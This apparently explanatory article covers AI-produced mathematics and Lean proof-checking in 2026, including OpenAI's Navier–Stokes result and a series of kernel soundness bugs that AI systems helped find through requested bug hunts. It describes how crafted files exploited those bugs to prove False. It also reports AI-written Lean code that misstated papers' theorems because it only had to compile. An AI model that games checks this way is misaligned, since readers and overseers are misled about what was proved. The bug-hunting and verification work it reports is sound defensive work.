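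The official problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Statement A is that smooth solutions always exist in infinite space when there is no external force. Statement B is the same claim for a pattern that repeats in every direction. Statements C and D are that solutions can break down in those two settings, and both allow an external force. OpenAI proved C and D.

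Lean versions of these statements were available before the proof. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, part of the *Formal Conjectures* collection, documents how they follow Fefferman's text. For example, his equation must hold from time 0 onwards, and there is no earlier time from which to measure a rate of change at 0, so the Lean version uses a one-sided derivative there. Such details are easy to get wrong. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Kim Morrison had raised problems with another project's Lean statement of the same question.

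Statement C explicitly allows an applied force, so a blow-up under one can meet the Clay Institute's terms. The Next Web treated this as an open question and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company had doubts. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved". Whether the Clay Institute awards a prize depends separately on its rules.

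### Whether the wording asked the right question

Many specialists had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without any external force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, quoted in Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, accepted that "the Clay Problem is settled" but said the main problem remained open. Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that OpenAI's proof builds on, replied that every known fluid is subject to some external force, so it makes sense to include one.

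Unlike gravity, the force f in OpenAI's solution is calculated from the flow. Any incompressible flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations if you set f to whatever remains after calculating the other terms. The hard part is choosing a flow that blows up while f stays smooth.

Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, proved in September that this construction can't work without the force. They consider flows with two properties of OpenAI's solution. The flow's average around a central axis obeys certain limits on its growth, and a shrinking core around the point of blow-up is exactly symmetric about that axis. They then suppose that the force is *real analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals a power series. A force of zero qualifies. The argument has three steps:

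1. An analytic force makes the velocity analytic at every moment before the blow-up.
2. Rotate the flow about the axis and subtract the original. The difference is zero in the symmetric core. An analytic function that is zero in a small ball is zero throughout the connected region around it, so the whole flow near the singular point is symmetric.
3. A symmetric flow that obeys the growth limits can't blow up.

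The force in OpenAI's construction therefore can't be zero throughout any neighbourhood of the blow-up, and it can't be analytic. The theorem covers only constructions with both properties, so a method that gave up the exactly symmetric core could fall outside it. Howlett overstated the result in reporting it as proof that OpenAI's method could never solve the full problem. Constantin and colleagues worked from the properties listed in OpenAI's paper and state that they haven't verified the proof.

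Other results make the force look less important, though they don't remove it. Lei and Ren show that if the fluid is already moving at the start, the force can be arbitrarily weak. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) show in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* that, for a fluid that starts at rest, arbitrarily close to every smooth force there is another that causes a blow-up. They make the given flow vanish in a small region and place a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution there. Their measure of closeness gives little weight to fine detail, so the result doesn't mean that a blow-up is likely under ordinary forces.

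In November 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blow-up without any force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Their method differs from OpenAI's, so it doesn't conflict with the September theorem. The proof has a Lean formalisation, but Tao thought the paper still needed work to be professionally written. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported a day after the release that a key numerical calculation was not yet public.

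### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They compare the task with the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook. The textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and uses one of them, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ), to define n* as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

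If n* exists, the remark is trivially true. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no n*, and r doesn't refer to anything. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the passage in that case. The translator therefore has to find out whether n* exists.

For a single n, a program can search for a solution and stop when it finds one. If there is no solution, the search never stops, so deciding whether a solution exists is a halting question. Mathematicians have proved that with nine or more unknowns, every halting question can take this form. The translator has to know whether at least one n has no solution, and there are infinitely many to check. Even a machine that answered every halting question correctly could keep checking one n after another and never reach a verdict. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder, without limit.

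Lean doesn't prevent the mistake. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so n* doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation gives n* = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark about r.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The translator must always give either a translation or a refusal. If it may answer "I can't tell", the theorem no longer applies. The paper itself says that AI systems will have to admit ignorance in many cases.
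- It must succeed for every polynomial on the list. A real textbook uses particular definitions, and its author has usually shown that the objects exist.
- It must settle whether n* exists before it translates. A translator could instead write "if n* exists, then…", which would let Lean check the algebra and show the reader what remains unproved.

The theorem matters little in practice. Human translators can't solve these problems either, yet people translate mathematics into Lean every day. The Navier–Stokes mismatches are also a different kind of problem. Nobody doubts that N⁻¹F exists, and anyone who finds the two estimates can see that m + 4 and m + 5 differ. The mismatches arose because the AI only had to produce a proof that compiled.

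A project by Meta is better evidence that faithful translation is currently difficult. In spring 2026, the company announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, checked it and couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had tested whether the translations were faithful, but other AI systems had done most of the testing.

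### OpenAI's October release

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Buzzard, writing on Xena, says that around 45% came with some Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them, roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on Mastodon, believes the same is true of the release's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture in topology.

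Buzzard's example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture. This conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, is that a number called the multiplicity can't fall when a ring is extended in a certain way. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself but isn't the full conjecture. The code is in a folder of challenge files for comparator. A successful comparator run would confirm that OpenAI had proved the theorem stated in the challenge file, but a reader who didn't open the file could think the run had confirmed Lech's conjecture.

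OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. He wrote in November that for many of the papers nobody had yet done all the tests needed to rely on the Lean code, although he had no reason to think any would fail.

A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formalisation catches such errors. About 55% of the papers had no code, so if code made no difference and the retractions were independent, there would be about a one in six chance that all three papers lacked it. The three may also share a single mistake, in which case the chance would be better than even.

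### A formal proof without a paper

Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with no written argument. Tao, who lists the result in its generalised form, ranked it last of three November announcements by how well people had digested them. An early look at the code suggested that the proof draws on the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures and theorems that connect number theory with other fields, but readers still had to extract the strategy from the code.

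If a proof exists only as code, there is no paper for it to differ from. Bastounis and colleagues argue that an incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be less valuable than a readable one, because mathematicians hope to use its ideas on other problems. If an AI system writes a paper from the code, the paper might misdescribe the proof. The theorem would still be secure, but somebody would have to check that the paper describes the proof that Lean accepted.

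## Errors in the checkers, and what AI systems found

A theorem that exists only as code is no more secure than the kernel that accepted it. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed seven soundness bugs in their kernel, all of which AI systems had helped find. One of the bugs had allowed the kernel to accept a "disproof" of a famous conjecture.

### Sound rules, faulty program

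A kernel is a program that is supposed to apply the rules of a logic. Mario Carneiro built a model of Lean's rules inside set theory, which shows that the rules can't produce a contradiction unless set theory does. But the model doesn't cover the kernel's C++ code. If a programmer forgets a check, the kernel will accept proofs that the rules forbid.

The mistakes can be subtle. A kernel must constantly decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Lean's test never confirms a false equality, but it sometimes misses a true one. It might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it had confirmed and merged them into groups, so after confirming the first two, it would also confirm the third.

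That answer is mathematically correct, but the kernel's results now depended on which queries it had already handled, according to the notes for version 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026). A crafted file exploited this to make the kernel generate a recursion rule that didn't match its own type, then derived a contradiction from the mismatch. The repaired kernel stores each pair of expressions separately.

### Why one proof of False is enough

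Someone who attacks a proof checker usually tries to prove `False`, a proposition that Lean defines to have no proofs. To use a proof of "A or B", a mathematician has to deal with both cases. With `False` there are no cases to deal with, so any conclusion follows:

```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

This theorem is correct, and harmless as long as nobody can supply `h`. But suppose a soundness bug lets someone construct a proof of `False` called `bad`. Then `anything RiemannHypothesis bad` proves the Riemann hypothesis, and `anything (¬RiemannHypothesis) bad` proves that it is false.

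Ordinary logic works the same way. If A and "not A" are both proved, then any statement B can be proved too. "A or B" follows from A, and "not A" rules out A, which leaves B. So anyone who can reproduce a contradiction that a checker accepts can get it to accept a proof of any statement. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on how densely spheres can be packed, lists consistency first among the things he values in mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) connects it with the reliability that science needs from mathematics.

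### An AI model looks for contradictions

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of `False` in several checkers. In about 72 hours, the model produced these:

| Checker | Proofs of `False` |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| nanoda (Lean, written in Rust) | 2 |
| lean4lean (Lean, written in Lean) | 1 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |

The numbers are not a fair ranking, because the model had better expert hints for Rocq than for Lean. Despite the count of zero, Lean's kernel had a bug when Claude searched it. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected by the bug that became public in July.

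### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, its list of axioms was empty, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready one hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

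The bug concerned *inductive types*, which are types defined by a list of ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a *nested* inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type. The definition below makes a tree out of a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

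To process such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that spells out what "a list of trees" is, and checks that type. If a container type took a parameter that none of its contents mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. An expression that broke the typing rules could therefore be used as that parameter, and the false proof relied on one.

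Ordinary Lean source code can't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the parameter before the definition reaches the kernel. The file had to use *metaprogramming* (code that runs inside Lean and constructs definitions or proofs) to pass the bad definition directly to the kernel.

nanoda did check the neglected parameter. But the old copy had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracts a field from a record, a checker must confirm that the record has the type the expression names, and nanoda didn't. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. The Collatz file put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the place where Lean's kernel didn't look.

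Oddly, one file exploited two unrelated bugs, one of which had only just been reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested that both bugs came to light in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that "this is going to keep happening."

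The Lean Language Reference acknowledges that the bug also worked against comparator, because the bad definition survives export to text. Someone who ran comparator with only Lean's own kernel would have accepted the disproof, though a current copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

Brossard built a separate demonstration that proved 0 = 1. Brossard also pointed out that the highest security certifications for products such as smart cards and avionics require formal proofs, and that any such proofs accepted by an affected checker would need rechecking. The advisory told users to install a test version of Lean, wrongly saying that no stable release had the fix. Version 4.32.2, dated 28 July, contained it. The bug was added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 20 August. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) attributes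 the record-type fault to Lean's kernel as well, while de Moura describes it as nanoda's.

While reviewing the fix, Arthur Adjedj raised a related kind of definition that it didn't cover. Nobody had derived a contradiction from it, so Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, part of a public collection of test files for checkers, allowed checkers to either accept or reject such definitions. Lean's kernel has rejected them since version 4.33.1. In a dispute, one checker may therefore accept a file that another rejects without either being unsound.

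### The bug hunt

Lean's developers had already fixed one kernel bug that month. Patrick Hulin found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the fix came out in version 4.32.1 on 22 July, three days before Kumar published his file. The kernel rejected definitions and theorems containing a stray variable, one that nothing in the expression introduces, but it did not check a third kind of declaration for such variables. The Lean Language Reference played down the danger, because code able to exploit the bug could already corrupt Lean by cruder means.

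After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. It found six more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. The release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), which came out on 10 August, classify three as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. Only one of the six could have got past comparator, and only if nobody ran a second kernel.

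OpenAI's internal models then found two more soundness bugs in the kernel. One was the faulty memory for equalities, and an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits for it. The other was in the code that decides whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable, so it has to stop users from extracting data from a proof. When the calculation for this check got stuck, the kernel should have rejected the expression, but it classified it as not a proposition and skipped the safeguard. nanoda had the same bug and accepted the bogus proof. The first fix missed a copy of the old code in another file, which the developers had to correct separately.

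Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, included these repairs and precautions against similar bugs. The kernel now also checks the recursion rules that it generates for each inductive type, which it previously used without checking. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, on the hunt as a whole. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) cites the two postmortems as evidence that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the kernel.

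By late August, seven soundness bugs had been found in a kernel that had survived 72 hours of attack in March. It is hard to say how much of this was due to better models and how much to a sudden increase in attention. Stérin's search and OpenAI's used different models, and OpenAI worked with the Lean FRO after a public failure had shown where to look.

### Faults below the kernel

A kernel with no bugs can still give a wrong answer if software it depends on fails. Lean's kernel uses the Lean runtime, which manages memory for every Lean program, and a separate library for arithmetic on very large numbers.

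Gopinathan had found a fault in the runtime in April, before the Collatz case. He was testing lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. The main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes how he gave a Claude agent the code to attack, with the theorems and documentation removed so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified.

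The agent used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which make it crash. Sixteen fuzzers worked for about 19 hours and ran the code more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find two faults elsewhere:

- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files trusted the size stated in the file, so a tiny file claiming an enormous size made the program run out of memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
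- The runtime could miscalculate a request for a huge block of memory and reserve only a few bytes. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

The result is good evidence for verification, since 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code. But the proofs assumed the runtime was correct, as every Lean proof does.

In August, OpenAI's models showed that a runtime fault could be used to prove a false statement, which Gopinathan had not done with the April fault. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can delete the object when none remain. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow the counter, make the runtime free an object that was still in use, and exploit that error to produce a proof of `False`. The fault was not in the C++ code that applies the rules of logic, and it did not affect kernels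 that don't use Lean's runtime.

The fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September relied on an error in another layer, the compiled code. The error was in a function that extracts part of a text. If the requested part starts far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The kernel uses the logical definition, so its results for the function were correct. The contradiction came in through native evaluation, which uses the compiled code, and Trail of Bits stressed that this was not a kernel bug.

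| Fault | Layer | What caught it or was unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variable in one kind of declaration | Kernel | Comparator |
| Unchecked parameter in a nested type | Kernel | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Equality test that depended on earlier questions | Kernel | nanoda |
| Stuck calculation treated as "not a proposition" | Kernel | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Overflow in the count of references | Runtime | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime |
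| Wrong results in rare cases from old versions of the large-number library | Arithmetic library | Kernels that don't use the library |
| Compiled text function that disagreed with its definition | Compiled code | The list of axioms |

### Should Lean restrict metaprogramming?

The Collatz file needed metaprogramming to reach the kernel, and triggering the first six mistakes that OpenAI's system found also required it. In the discussion after the Collatz case, one suggestion was therefore to remove metaprogramming from Lean or restrict it so that nobody could write such an attack.

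De Moura calls this misguided. Lean's design treats the elaborator as untrusted, and in his words, "Soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component refusing to build a bad term." Someone determined to cheat could skip the elaborator by writing a compiled `.olean` file directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject every bad definition itself.

This argument about what soundness should rest on is convincing. In Comparator, for example, the kernel reads exported text, which looks the same whether a metaprogram or a person with a text editor produced it. Restrictions could still be useful as an extra filter. Two sides drawing up a checking standard might require the proposer to use only the tactics in a named library, which would block the easiest way to cheat with little inconvenience to an honest proposer. That rule would not, however, protect against someone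 who submits compiled or exported files.

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published two days before de Moura's postmortem, argues instead for changing the kernel, because systems such as Lean and Rocq build too much into it. Inductive types and recursive functions are part of their basic rules, so a bug in the code for either can produce a contradiction. Isabelle uses code outside the kernel to construct both from a few simple axioms. If that code has a bug, the construction fails or the kernel rejects it.

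The later bug reports support Paulson's criticism. In at least three of the seven kernel bugs, the fault or the attack on it involved inductive types. Paulson concedes that the alternative is tedious to build, and compares the work to breaking rocks. He also concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own. Lean can't easily change its foundations now because millions of lines of proofs depend on them, but its developers accept part of the criticism. De Moura says Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean whose rules would be easier to validate.

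### What the bugs mean for accepted theorems

A soundness bug lets someone construct an invalid proof that the checker accepts, but it doesn't affect theorems whose proofs never use the faulty step. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0, the last three ways to prove `False`, two in the kernel and one in the runtime, all needed deliberately constructed input. These bugs matter to anyone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to people who only build their own ordinary code.

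After a kernel bug is fixed, mathematicians can also recheck old results. Lean keeps its proof terms, so they can run a proof through the repaired kernel, as Brossard advised, and it will fail if it relied on the bug. A journal that discovers a gap in its refereeing can't recheck its published papers so easily. In his first postmortem, de Moura names only the Collatz "disproof" as having depended on the nested-type bug.

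The reassurance about ordinary code doesn't apply to unreviewed AI-written proofs, which Lean's manual classes as untrusted. Critics also had more reason to doubt the Collatz file, because a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture invites suspicion. A bad proof of something that everyone already believed would attract much less.

Writing about the episode on Xena, Buzzard rejects both the view that a theorem is certainly correct because Lean accepted it and the view that acceptance means little because the kernel has had a soundness bug. The record supports him, since rechecking with a repaired kernel rules out the known bugs but can't show how many remain. One unsuccessful attack also proves little, as the failed search in March showed.

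## Independent and verified kernels

A soundness bug in Lean's official kernel does little harm if a second kernel without the bug checks the same proof. An *independent* kernel is a checker for the same logic, written separately from the first. A *verified* kernel comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with both kinds.

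### What a second kernel adds

Suppose a bad proof gets past kernel A with probability p and past kernel B with probability q. If the kernels fail independently, it gets past both with probability pq. When p and q are both 1/1,000, that is one in a million. Without independence, the formula is:

```
P(both accept) = p × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)
```

If kernel B is a copy of kernel A, it accepts every bad proof that A accepts, so the second check adds nothing. Separately written kernels can also fail together, because some proofs are harder to judge than others. Suppose one bad proof in 100 involves a tricky part of the logic, where each kernel wrongly accepts one proof in ten, independently of the other, and neither makes mistakes elsewhere. Each kernel then has an error rate of 1/1,000. But both accept a bad proof with probability 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is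 a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their error rates.

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but at least two failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, far more than independent errors would produce.

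Lean's kernels have also shared bugs. lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's kernel written in Lean, had the same bug that let through the Collatz "disproof". De Moura explains that its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code, so it lacked the same check. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is more independent, but it shared one of the bugs that OpenAI's models found in August.

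These probabilities describe accidental errors. Someone who wants to cheat can search for a single file that gets past both kernels, as the Collatz file did by combining two unrelated bugs. A second kernel makes the search harder, since the attacker needs an unrepaired bug in each kernel at the same time, but it only helps if users keep both up to date. Such attacks may still be rare. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

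Paulson doubts that second kernels are worthwhile. Writing just after the Collatz case, he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it won't start when the first one breaks down. However, nanoda caught all six mistakes that OpenAI's cybersecurity system found in the official kernel that summer. These aren't quite counterexamples to Paulson's claim, because a bug hunter already knew about each fault, but they show that a second kernel would have stopped those attacks.

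### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs Lean checkers on the same collection of test files. At the end of November 2026 it had 36 checkers, including programs written in Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The tests included 97 invalid proofs to reject, 150 valid proofs to accept, and 30 corner cases where either answer is allowed because nobody knows how to derive a contradiction from them.

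The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. A checker can also *decline* a test that uses a feature it doesn't support, and the site counts crashes and timeouts as declined. The table shows the official kernel and the four others that come with Lean. Its last column shows how often each checker's result matched the official kernel's on the 28 corner cases that the official kernel accepted or rejected.

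| Kernel | Language | Invalid proofs accepted (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Same answer as official (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | 0 | 150 | – |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 143 | 25 |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 148 | 23 |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 144 | 18 |
| con-ron | Rust | 0 | 144 | 18 |

lean4lean rejected the seven valid proofs it failed to accept, while the other three kernels declined theirs. The last column is a rough sign of how much the kernels have in common. lean4lean, the port, agrees with the official kernel most often, and con-leche differs from it most.

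In the Arena's results, nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and six of the nine accept the same one, a test called `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. These six include programs in Rust, C++, Fortran and Lean. nanoclo, in Rust, accepts two invalid proofs, and lazylean, in C++, accepts those two and one more. If their errors were unrelated, the expected number of shared errors would be 2 × 3 / 97, or about 0.06. This suggests that different programmers, or the AI systems they use, get the same details wrong. It doesn't measure how often kernels fail together on ordinary proofs, because the tests include files built around known bugs and so aren't a random sample.

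Counting kernels is a poor way to measure protection, because some kernels share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes one entry as an experimental fork of nanoda that skips a comparison to save time, so running both would run much of the same code twice. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, the developer of another Rust kernel stresses that it is not a nanoda fork. Developers' assurances about soundness also need testing. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but that kernel accepts two of the invalid proofs.

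### The lake check command

Few mathematicians will install several kernels and learn to run each one. Lean 4.35 therefore added the command `lake check`, which de Moura introduced in October. It exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox, using a program that contains only the official kernel.

The strictest mode, `lake check --paranoid`, also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a second build of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, the component that assigns memory to a program. If a fault corrupts the memory, this build stops with an error, while the ordinary build might continue and give a wrong answer. This defends against runtime faults such as the reference counter overflow that OpenAI's models exploited in August.

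The command only tests whether the proofs are valid. Checking whether the theorem matches the challenge file still requires comparator or a similar tool.

### con-leche and its theorem

Tests can reveal errors in a kernel but can't rule them out, so Breitner decided that Lean needed a checker backed by a proof. On 30 July, he asked Claude to build a *verifying* checker, a modified version of nanoda that would justify every step. Whenever it simplified an expression, it had to prove, in a small system for reasoning about sets, that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. Every proof it accepted would come with its own justification, though this wouldn't show that the program was correct in general.

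After a few weeks the prototype could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to build and carry around large statements about sets. It also had to repeat checks that were probably unnecessary for correctness, just to complete its justifications. For example, before applying a function to an argument, it had to confirm again that the argument belonged to the function's domain. Breitner calls this overhead the "certification tax" and eventually abandoned the approach.

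Breitner's tool `lean-inductive-models`, a surviving by-product, can construct any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones: equality, quotients, a type with one member, pairs and the natural numbers. It also proves that the constructed types follow the expected rules. Paulson wants proof assistants to use this kind of construction instead of putting inductive types into the kernel.

con-leche, the kernel that followed, is verified once and for all. De Moura calls it the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and its proof, with Breitner closely supervising the work. The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An *environment* is the whole collection of definitions, axioms and theorems in a file. A *model* assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each object of the type.

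In the model, `False` corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would have to correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members. So con-leche can't accept such a proof, however the file is constructed. The theorem rules out programming mistakes like the official kernel's unchecked parameter, provided the set theory used for the model is free of contradiction.

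That set theory goes beyond the usual axioms, known as ZFC. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite a known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many *strongly inaccessible cardinals* is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Someone who doubts that this set theory is consistent therefore has equal reason to doubt Lean's logic. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

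A more awkward problem is that the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a bug in the official kernel might have let a faulty proof through. Other kernels can check the same proof, though. The Arena includes a 669-megabyte test named after con-leche, apparently an export of this project, and nanoda, lean4lean and kiota all accept it. A faulty proof would have had to get past all of them. The soundness bugs that Lean's developers repaired late in August could also be triggered only by deliberately constructed files, so a proof written in good faith is unlikely to have relied on a similar bug.

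A person must also read the theorem, because no kernel can check whether the theorem uses the right definition of "model". The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof or follows Lean's rules exactly. Con-leche could accept a step that Lean's rules forbid, as long as the step is true in the model.

### con-ron and the state of lean4lean

con-leche's theorem is about the program as written in Lean. To run it, a computer needs Lean's compiler and runtime, including the library for large numbers, and the theorem doesn't cover any of these. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The result is con-ron.

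A fault in Lean's runtime could still make con-leche give a wrong answer, but Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same fault. Running both kernels therefore protects well against this kind of error. It protects much less against a mistake in con-leche's theorem, because con-ron inherits con-leche's algorithm and soundness argument. The two kernels give the same answer on all 30 of the Arena's corner cases, as expected from a faithful translation.

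In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis using both new kernels, the official kernel, and several third-party checkers written in different programming languages. Dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export file.

lean4lean is an older and more ambitious project. Carneiro wants to formalise Lean's type theory itself and then prove that the kernel implements it. In August, the consistency proof didn't yet cover inductive types, the part with the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks that anyone completing the proof would have found the bug at that point. In October he expected the verification to be finished within a few months. Breitner wrote on 3 December that, according to rumours, AI had completed the theory but nobody had published it yet.

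lean4lean's closeness to the official kernel makes it a weak second opinion, but it also makes its verification more valuable. A proof that lean4lean is correct would be good evidence that the official kernel's algorithm is sound, though not that its C++ code contains no slips.

### Earlier verified checkers

Other proof assistants had verified checkers first. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, and describes Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as "the ultimate" choice. Candle's developers compile it with CakeML, a verified compiler, so their proof extends to the machine code. con-leche has no such guarantee for its machine code and relies on con-ron to make a compiler fault less likely to matter. But HOL Light has a much simpler logic than Lean, which makes its kernel easier to verify.

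MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project that uses Rocq to verify a checker for a large part of Rocq's own logic. Its main theorem is that the checker accepts exactly what the written rules allow. This is stronger than con-leche's theorem in one respect, because it also rules out wrongly rejecting a valid proof. But MetaRocq has to assume that calculations in Rocq's logic always terminate, and it doesn't construct a set-theoretic model to show that the rules are consistent.

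### When kernels disagree

Lean's developers point out in a presentation that a disagreement between kernels is useful because it can expose a bug that neither would have revealed alone. De Moura asks users to report any disagreements they find. A majority vote is not a reliable way to resolve them, since several of the kernels may be copies of one another or share a mistake.

The two sides should first check that the disagreement is real. Both kernels must be up to date and must have read the same export file, which a hash can confirm. A kernel that declined the file or ran out of time hasn't rejected it.

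The next step is to shrink the example. An export lists its declarations in order, and a kernel checks each one against those before it, so an investigator can usually find the first declaration where the kernels disagree. The investigator can then delete everything that declaration doesn't depend on and simplify the rest as long as the kernels still disagree. Gopinathan shrank the Collatz repository in a similar way before reporting the bug.

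Once the example is small enough to read, someone has to compare the disputed step with a written account of Lean's type theory, such as Carneiro's. If the rules forbid the step, the kernel that accepted it accepts too much, but this isn't always a soundness bug. When the Arena opened in January 2026, James Hanson noticed in the discussion *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) that nanoda failed one test by accepting a theorem whose statement wasn't a proposition. Calling the number 5 a theorem breaks Lean's rules but doesn't prove anything false. To show that such an error is dangerous, someone has to derive `False` from it.

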